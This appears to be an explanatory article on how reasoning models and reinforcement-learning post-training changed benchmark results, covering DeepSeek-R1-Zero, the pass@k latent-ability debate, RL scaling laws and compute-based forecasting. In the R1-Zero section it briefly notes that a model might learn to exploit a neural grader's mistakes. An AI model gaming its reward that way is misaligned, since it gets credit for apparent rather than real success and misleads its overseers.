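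OpenAI measured ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, 1,258 for o1-preview and 1,673 for o1 in simulated contests that allowed ten submissions per problem. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of d points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. o1's 865-point lead over GPT-4o therefore gives it odds of about 145 to 1.

Unlike a percentage, an Elo rating has no ceiling, so it avoids much of the trouble with S-curves. OpenAI's percentiles show how a bounded scale can mislead. o1-preview was rated 450 points above GPT-4o, which moved it from the 11th percentile of human competitors to the 62nd. o1 gained another 415 points but reached only the 89th percentile. The first gain raised the percentile more because more human competitors have ratings in that range.

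The newsletter The Pulse gives the released o3 a rating of 2,706, another 1,033 points higher. OpenAI's second step was therefore slightly larger than its first, which is hard to reconcile with a pure level shift. The second step fits the catch-up argument, because OpenAI (2025) reports tenfold increases in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes only one earlier rating, so it doesn't give a rate for converting either step into years.

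At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, placing it in the 49th percentile. The problems were new, so this score is good evidence against contamination. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

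*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 later passed the threshold with only 50 submissions and without the hand-designed selection strategy that the o1 version had needed. Contamination is harder to rule out this time because OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, using a version whose training included more recent data.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from public Python projects, is closer to a programmer's daily work. The model gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and its changes must pass tests that it can't see. In one item, a function in the astronomy library Astropy gives wrong results when a user nests one compound model inside another. The accepted fix changes one value in one line, and most of the difficulty is in finding that line.

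Epoch AI records a best score of 55.0% before o3. The version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 scored 71.7%, and the released version scored close to that, at 69.1%. OpenAI used only the 477 tasks that ran on its own systems. If the released version had failed the other 23, it would have scored about 66%, still well above the old record.

The benchmark was only four months old when OpenAI announced o3, too new for a reliable yearly rate of improvement, but the following year offers a comparison. The record rose by 17 points with o3 and then by only 9 during all of 2025, to 80.9%. Part of the slowdown came from the shrinking room for improvement, since all models together had solved 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's runs.

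The old SWE-bench record also belonged to an agent, software that lets a language model search files, edit code and run programs. Better agent software can raise the score without any change to the model, so SWE-bench measures the effect of reasoning training less directly than AIME or Codeforces.

### Where scores hardly moved

Epoch AI found that reasoning models did hardly any better than other models on GeoBench, in which a model must guess where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark, in which models write short fiction. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern early on, when its human raters compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The raters clearly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, and o1-preview brought minimal improvement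 in editing text.

Gains were uneven even within a single test, GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI measured a rise from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Biology questions may depend more on knowing facts and less on long calculations, in which case a longer chain of thought would help less.

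Epoch AI tentatively attributes the flat results to the lack of checkable answers and, for GeoBench, to the need to interpret images. But it also found exceptions, such as VPCT, which uses images too and on which reasoning models do better on average. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, o1 and two versions of o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably took more compute to train. So it was hard to predict which test scores would rise.

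Reasoning models showed essentially no gain over their ordinary counterparts on only about a tenth of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare them. On most of the others, they scored more than five percentage points higher. The one-tenth figure probably understates the share of tasks that the new method didn't improve, because benchmark designers prefer questions with short, checkable answers and rarely include tasks like editing a friend's letter.

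### The same tests in late 2026

Most of these benchmarks are now too easy to separate the leading models. AIME was the first to become too easy. With a Python tool, the small o4-mini averaged 99.5% on the 2025 exam, according to OpenAI. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for that model. The released o3 had scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 about seventeen months earlier. The page no longer includes AIME or SWE-bench Verified. On the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest part, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

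ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small games that come without instructions, so the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. As with o3, the set-up around the model changed the score by tens of points.

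Newer coding tests still leave room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model set a record on Epoch AI's combined mathematics index but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index.

The harder mathematics benchmarks that followed use research problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly on its own, and the best system, which was built on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and allowed each AI $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four AIs solved none. Larger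 efforts outside the benchmark have gone further. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models, as djbinder recounts.

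## Experiments that add reinforcement learning to a fixed base model

Researchers can't tell from the scores of o1 and GPT-4o alone how much the new training contributed, because OpenAI has published too little about how the models differ. They can measure the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly by testing the same pretrained model before and after it, since pretraining compute stays the same.

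### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known experiment of this kind is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built while developing R1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and skipped the usual first step of fine-tuning on worked examples.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct final answer, which a program checked by comparing it with a known answer or by running the model's code on test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to grade the reasoning because the model might have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

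The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The algorithm weighted each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. A correct response gets a weight of +3.9 if it is the only correct one of the 16, but +0.26 if 15 are correct. Correct responses to hard questions therefore change the model much more than correct responses to easy ones.

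The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The version published in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), gives the same starting score but a final score of 77.9%. Both versions report 86.7% with majority voting. On a 15-problem exam, the *Nature* scores are equivalent to an increase from about 2 correct answers to about 12.

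Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model checked its own work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length jumped. Some of the gain therefore depends on using much more inference compute than the base model did.

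The base model's 15.6% is also a low starting point, because a model that has only been pretrained has not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, which adds conventional post-training to the same base, is a more demanding comparison. Guo and colleagues (2025) report its scores in a supplement to the *Nature* article.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
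| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 12.2% |

Measured against V3, the gain on AIME is 39 points instead of 62. The Chinese olympiad is the better check for contamination because it took place after the base model's training data ended in July 2024, and the gain there is even larger. But the same training added only one point on software repairs and lowered the score on code editing. R1-Zero followed formatting instructions poorly, which probably explains much of that drop.

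DeepSeek published enough detail to put an upper limit on the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The run produced 5.3 million responses, and V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters per token. Training takes the usual two operations per parameter to write each token and six to learn from it, plus two to compare the model with a reference copy. If every response had run to the maximum length, the total would be about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, excluding the extra compute for attention over long texts. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning added at most a few per cent. That is well below the 20% that Epoch AI estimated for R1, even though R1's reinforcement learning took less chip time than R1-Zero's. Guo and colleagues put the cost of the R1-Zero run at $202,000.

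The curve fitted to the Chinchilla data implies that spending 5% more compute on pretraining instead would have lowered the reducible part of the loss by less than 1%. Even if the extra compute counts as pretraining, the curve does not come close to predicting the rise in R1-Zero's scores.

### The dispute over latent ability

R1-Zero may have learned to reason during reinforcement learning, or the training may have made it use an ability it already had. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek lean towards the second view. They conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute bring it out. The training data for V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it already contained many examples of worked reasoning.

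Researchers test for latent ability by giving the base model many attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out the arithmetic. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. The average scores are then:

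| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model solves more of the test if it gets at least 14 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In one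 run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. A program that guessed an AIME answer at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. It did so for five of six AIME problems, but six are too few to show much. The coding results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

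Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the answers the base model was most likely to write. This fits the idea that training mainly shifts probability towards good answers the base model could already produce, although the published comparison uses only two AIME problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning (here R1's), beat its base model at every k. A base model's pass@k therefore shows, at best, the limit of what it can learn from the kind of reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues tested, not from post-training in general.

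### Replies to the pass@k result

One reply is that most experiments stopped too early. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning kept the trained model ahead of the base model even at large k. Yue and colleagues had left open the possibility that longer training would do this. When they raised the number of responses per question from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

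*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has gained new abilities, so a fall in the average is weak evidence that it has gained none. The study therefore tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but other problems stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the training updates came only from the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

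This is good evidence that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts, but weaker evidence that the base model lacked the ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to training that may settle on a wrong approach before a correct one has turned up, so they should be concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves. In the example above, the base model solves the second problem 2% of the time, so there is an 85% chance that eight training attempts would all fail. If this explanation is right, the losses come partly from how developers train, and a better method could avoid them.

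In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The BoxNet result is hard to reconcile with the claim, in the full title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

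Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after training, using 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that the base model hadn't used on the same question. On one coding question, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, whereas the trained model used a faster binary search in 11. Again, 16 attempts are too few to rule out that the base model uses a strategy rarely. A strategy that it uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of such samples.

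Evidence from inside the networks is still narrow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors and concluded that reinforcement learning changes the final choice of output but not those representations. This supports the latent view for arithmetic errors but provides little evidence about longer plans or proofs.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that solving a long problem requires every step to succeed, so small improvements in each step compound. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even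 though reinforcement learning taught it no new kind of step.

Whether anyone could have measured the base model's probability of success matters more to a forecaster than whether that probability was exactly zero. A rate of one success in a hundred attempts would have been easy to detect, but one in 70,000 would probably have been measured as zero.

### What a warning could have looked like

If much of the ability was latent, forecasters could have tested for it before o1 appeared. Testing a model like V3-Base on the 30 AIME problems from one year, with 1,024 attempts at each and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.001% of its pretraining compute. Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 was this kind of test.

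Statistics can make such tests even cheaper. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the average pass@k of a whole benchmark often follows a simple curve:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but a benchmark may contain many problems with tiny probabilities of success, which make the average success rate rise slowly. By estimating how those probabilities are distributed, the researchers recovered the exponent b with 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute than the usual fit needed. They demonstrated this reduction on synthetic data, where the true value of b was known. The method assumes that problems the model has not yet been observed to solve follow the same distribution as the rest.

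High-k sampling would have been useful for warning of a possible capability jump, but poor for predicting its size or timing. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that, for all of them, pass@1 after training was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Using pass@256 to predict the score after training would therefore have given a much too high estimate. A forecaster could correct for this with data from earlier pairs of base and trained models, but there were hardly any public pairs before 2025. The measurement also doesn't show when a developer will find a training method that works.

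Fine-tuning a base model on worked solutions is a more direct test of what it can learn. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's solutions scored 55.5% on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter model also did better after learning from R1 than after reinforcement learning. But the best solutions for such a test came from a reasoning model, so testers could not have used distillation to foresee the improvement in small models until R1 or a similar model existed. Before then, they would have had to use human solutions or the base model's own correct answers, which might have revealed much less of what the model could learn.

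The best warning of R1-Zero's jump in capability was probably a small trial of the same method. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek first experimented with a model of about 30 billion parameters, and that promising results gave the team the confidence to scale up to R1-Zero. This gave DeepSeek some advance notice, but outsiders mostly had none, since the January report describes R1-Zero as the first open research to show that reinforcement learning alone could produce this kind of reasoning. Now that the method is public, an outside evaluator with access to a base model can run a similar trial, though it will only reveal gains from methods the evaluator knows about.

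### Does reinforcement learning have its own curve?

Once a developer has started training, it can fit a curve to the new method. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which Cheng and colleagues write as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how abruptly the score rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Khatri and colleagues found that the curve could predict how longer runs would score on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

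The main alternative is a straight line on the same logarithmic scale:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Here b sets the slope, C_ref is a reference amount of compute and R₀ is the score at that amount. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, which is how OpenAI's plots of o1's AIME accuracy looked. The line has no upper limit, so it must eventually stop fitting the scores on a test with a maximum of 100%.

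The two laws can agree for a while and then come apart. Take an S-curve with R₀ = 15, A = 80 and B = 1, and draw the straight line through its values at half of C_mid and at C_mid itself:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 76.2% | 90.8% |
| 32 | 78.0% | 101.7% |

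A test at twice the fitted compute could not tell these two curves apart, though they disagree by almost 15 points at 16 times.

Cheng and colleagues ran a test of about that length. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both laws reliably predicted mathematics scores and the average across benchmarks, but their predictions for coding and planning were less stable. The run trained only on mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems began to level off, as the S-curve predicts. Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws mathematically, but only as approximations over a limited range of compute, so their theory gives little reason to trust either law far beyond the data.

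A twofold range of compute is also small given how fast developers scaled up. At OpenAI's pace from o1 to o3, compute doubles in about five weeks.

Model size follows a pattern too. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and tracked L, the share of test problems that a model got wrong. They found

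log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters, and k(N) measures how quickly it learns. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but k(N) approaches a limit, K_max, and the gains from size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion parameters and successfully predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The same form fitted Llama 3 models.

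This result supports part of the case for pretraining curves, because a stronger base model gains more from the new method. But forecasters can't estimate k(N) from pretraining results alone, because they also need data from reinforcement learning runs. The training also brought only marginal gains on code and science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles, so an accurate curve for mathematics can still be a bad guide to general capability.

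Researchers have not agreed on one form for the scaling law for reinforcement learning. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) note that some studies find that gains in the success rate level off, while others find that the error rate falls as a power of compute. They describe scaling after pretraining as less universal than scaling during it. All these curves also depend on the training recipe staying the same. For example, a curve fitted to R1-Zero's earlier steps would miss its jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

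### From small open models to frontier laboratories

Most of the evidence about latent ability and scaling comes from small models and short runs. The 200 steps that Cheng and colleagues used for their fits took at most about 4 × 10^21 FLOP on the Qwen model, counted the same way as for R1-Zero. The open experiments tested predictions over a factor of two, but if a frontier developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP, its run is about 25,000 times larger than those 200 steps.

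The scale matters especially for the pass@k dispute. If longer training on harder problems can extend what a model solves, as ProRL and the overtraining study suggest, frontier models may have gone far beyond their base models even though small ones mostly haven't. But frontier base models are stronger and may contain more latent ability, so reinforcement learning may instead have extended them less than it extended small models. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI and its main rivals don't usually release the base models behind their reasoning models.

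Most of these experiments use single questions with one final answer, whereas frontier developers now also train models to work through long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might let a model discover approaches that its base model lacks. Their result therefore doesn't establish a limit on what that kind of training will do.

Base models have also changed. The training data of a Qwen or DeepSeek base model from 2024 or 2025 may include many solutions from the web that earlier AI models wrote, which would give reinforcement learning more existing ability to build on. An experiment on such a model can show that its ability was latent in 2025, but not that sampling a 2023 base model would have given the same warning.

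Cheng and colleagues cite some published evidence from a large developer. In its April 2026 announcement of the Muse Spark model, Meta reported that scores on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. This smooth progress makes it more plausible that large runs are predictable, but predicting scores on new problems before the run would be a stronger test.

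## Testing whether pretraining compute still predicts scores

Forecasters outside the laboratories can rarely train large models, so they mostly work from public scores. They usually fit a curve to older or weaker models and test how well it predicts the scores of newer or stronger ones. If reasoning training has weakened the link between pretraining compute and scores, newer models should score above the curve, mainly on tasks where reasoning helps.

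### Compute as a predictor before the reasoning models

David Owen ran a test like this on public models from several developers in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). An S-curve in compute predicted a model's average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, to within about 6 percentage points, even when the model used ten times as much compute as those in the fit. Predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate, with an average error of about 18 points.

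Part of the difficulty is that developers get different results from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by using two equations, which in simplified form are

capability = θ·log C + ν

score = σ(β·capability + α)

C is pretraining compute and σ is the standard S-curve. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently one family of models, such as Llama 2, turns compute into capability. The constants β and α describe the benchmark and are the same for every family. Ruan and colleagues estimated a model's capability from its scores on standard benchmarks. Among 77 base models, one number close to an average of all the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers explained about 97%.

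Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more. On four tasks that earlier researchers had called unpredictable, its predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute. The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of much weaker models. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before testing them on newer models. The curves remained accurate for the 20 newer models they had collected by 1 September, but this test did not include o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September.

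The method still couldn't have predicted o1. These equations treat a reasoning model as part of a new family, and nobody knows that family's θ and ν until one of its models has been tested. After a few tests, a forecaster could predict the model's scores on other benchmarks, which would help register a jump but not predict it in advance. Ruan and colleagues correctly predicted the gains stronger models would get from being prompted to write out their reasoning, but they based this on results from weaker models that had already used the technique.

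Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared compute with the calendar. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date into four groups, and repeatedly fitted a curve to the earlier groups to predict the next. Some of their forecasts went straight to the benchmark score. Others first predicted a broader measure of capability, either a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers or a general factor like Ruan and colleagues' first number. For the best models at each date or level of compute, the typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

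| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through user ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute and release date predicted scores about equally well when used directly, and date did better with an intermediate step. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that date works because it reflects both larger training runs and better methods. However, few models were on the frontier, and some of the test windows lasted only two months, so the table favors date only slightly. Date is also a poor guide to ordinary models, since developers release small, cheap ones all the time. When the researchers predicted every model's score directly, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using date.

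These benchmarks mostly consist of questions with short answers, but Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for agents. In February 2025, they used release dates and user ratings to predict that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. They warned that this might be too low, because nearly all the models in their fit predated reasoning training. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. Their S-curve allowed scores to reach 100%, which may have been too high a ceiling for a test with problems that no model in Epoch AI's runs had solved. The forecast was also made after o1 and the announcement of o3, so it is weak evidence on whether a time trend could have predicted the original jump.

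### A boundary fitted to 7,000 models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether pretraining compute predicts scores. The researchers used scores for about 5,000 models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran until March 2025, and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. All are open models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, so many share the same pretraining. The researchers asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and their best post-training.

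Their answer is an upper boundary, the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed:

q(C) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and b, which cannot be negative, sets how steeply the boundary rises. To fit it, Zhang and colleagues penalised each model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it. The best fit leaves about 2% of models above the curve. One odd model can distort a simpler boundary drawn through the highest score at each level of compute. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%.

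The researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next period's models. If the boundary still holds, 98% of the new models should score below it. Coverage error is the actual share minus 98%. An error of −2.5 points means that 4.5% of the new models scored above the old boundary, instead of the expected 2%.

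| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | Logic and language puzzles | 70.0% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries and other long problems | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Mostly |
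| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | No |

The coverage error stayed within 2 points on the first four benchmarks, but too many new models exceeded the boundary on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, a separate analysis of the released scores, found an average error of −2.5 points on those two benchmarks and +1.4 on the other four, which means the old boundary was slightly too high for those four.

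Only 2% of models are supposed to be above the boundary, so an error of −2 points would mean that twice as many are above it as intended. Across all six benchmarks, a flat line that ignores compute had an average calibration error of 3.6 points on the next period's models, against 2.2 for the S-curve. Accounting for compute clearly helps, though only moderately by this measure.

The test was also fairly easy. Consecutive periods shared many base models, and each period contained more than 100 versions of Llama 3 8B, so much of the test measured whether people would fine-tune the same models better three months later. Zhang and colleagues also checked each boundary only within the range of compute used to fit it, so they didn't test the harder forecast that a developer needs before a record-sized training run.

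Their own 2,400 models extend the evidence to March 2026 and include newer families such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The old boundaries still held on most benchmarks, and MATH was again the main exception. On MATH, the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute and hardly at all for those with little. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found in controlled experiments that larger models learned more from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

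### Mathematics at 13 billion parameters

A separate fit in the study uses model size and release date instead of compute. In this fit, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. The odds of a correct answer therefore increased about 500-fold on MATH and 6-fold on MMLU-Pro, a difference far too large to come from the shape of the S-curve.

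Some of the rise from 3% to 94% comes from more pretraining compute, because developers now train models of the same size on much more text. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the same model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for Qwen3, would take 18 times as much compute.

Model size continued to matter. In the fit, its effect on the MATH boundary roughly tripled over the period, and its effect on MMLU-Pro went from nothing to substantial. Zhang and colleagues describe MMLU-Pro as still limited by scale, since small models remain well behind large ones. On MATH, good small models have nearly caught up with the best scores.

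Faulty marking exaggerated some of the early differences between models. The leaderboard's software had rejected many correct answers because of their format. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face re-marked all 3,751 submitted models. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, while scores for Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. Errors that large could distort comparisons between model families, but the average change is small compared with a rise of 91 points.

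Contamination is another possible explanation for gains in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues checked 90 models to see whether those released after the 2025 AIME did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. The newer models did somewhat better, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15).

### The tests left little room for reasoning

Hugging Face's published leaderboard settings show that the four benchmarks with stable boundaries are all multiple-choice. On such tasks, according to Morph's *LLM Eval Harness*, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as the answer. The model doesn't generate any text, so a reasoning model tested this way has to answer without its chain of thought.

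The stability of those four boundaries is therefore poor evidence that reasoning training left the old relation between compute and scores intact. It better supports the narrower claim that newer post-training does little for multiple-choice answers when the model can't think first. Boundaries moved only on the two benchmarks where models write their answers.

Even there, the set-up didn't favour long reasoning. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that some chat models scored considerably lower on MATH than their base models, apparently because they wrote too much. Zhang and colleagues say they followed the leaderboard's procedure for the newer models, but they don't specify a limit on answer length or a thinking mode. With longer reasoning, some of these models might have exceeded the old boundaries by more.

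But reasoning training can't explain all of the movement. The MATH boundary failed most clearly in the first comparison, between models released up to June 2024 and those released from July to September. That period ended before DeepSeek published R1, and o1-preview came out only in its last few weeks. Developers must already have been getting more mathematical ability from the same compute, perhaps through better training data or ordinary fine-tuning.

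The researchers also fitted boundaries to leading closed models whose pretraining compute is known or estimated. Scores on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH and a mock AIME did not. This is a weak result on its own, because there are few such models and MATH leaves the best ones little room to improve. But it is what one would expect if developers had started to improve mathematics scores by means other than pretraining.

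Zhang and colleagues say that a new kind of training would put too many models above their boundary in the following period, and that they would then need to fit a new one. Their method can therefore detect a jump within about three months, provided the test lets the models use what they have learned.

### Converting the gain into compute

To calculate the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, researchers fit an S-curve of score against pretraining compute to one developer's ordinary models. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide it by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

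On an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100%, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, m. If the ordinary model lies on the curve and the reasoning model's odds are R times as high, then

gain = 10^(log R / log m)

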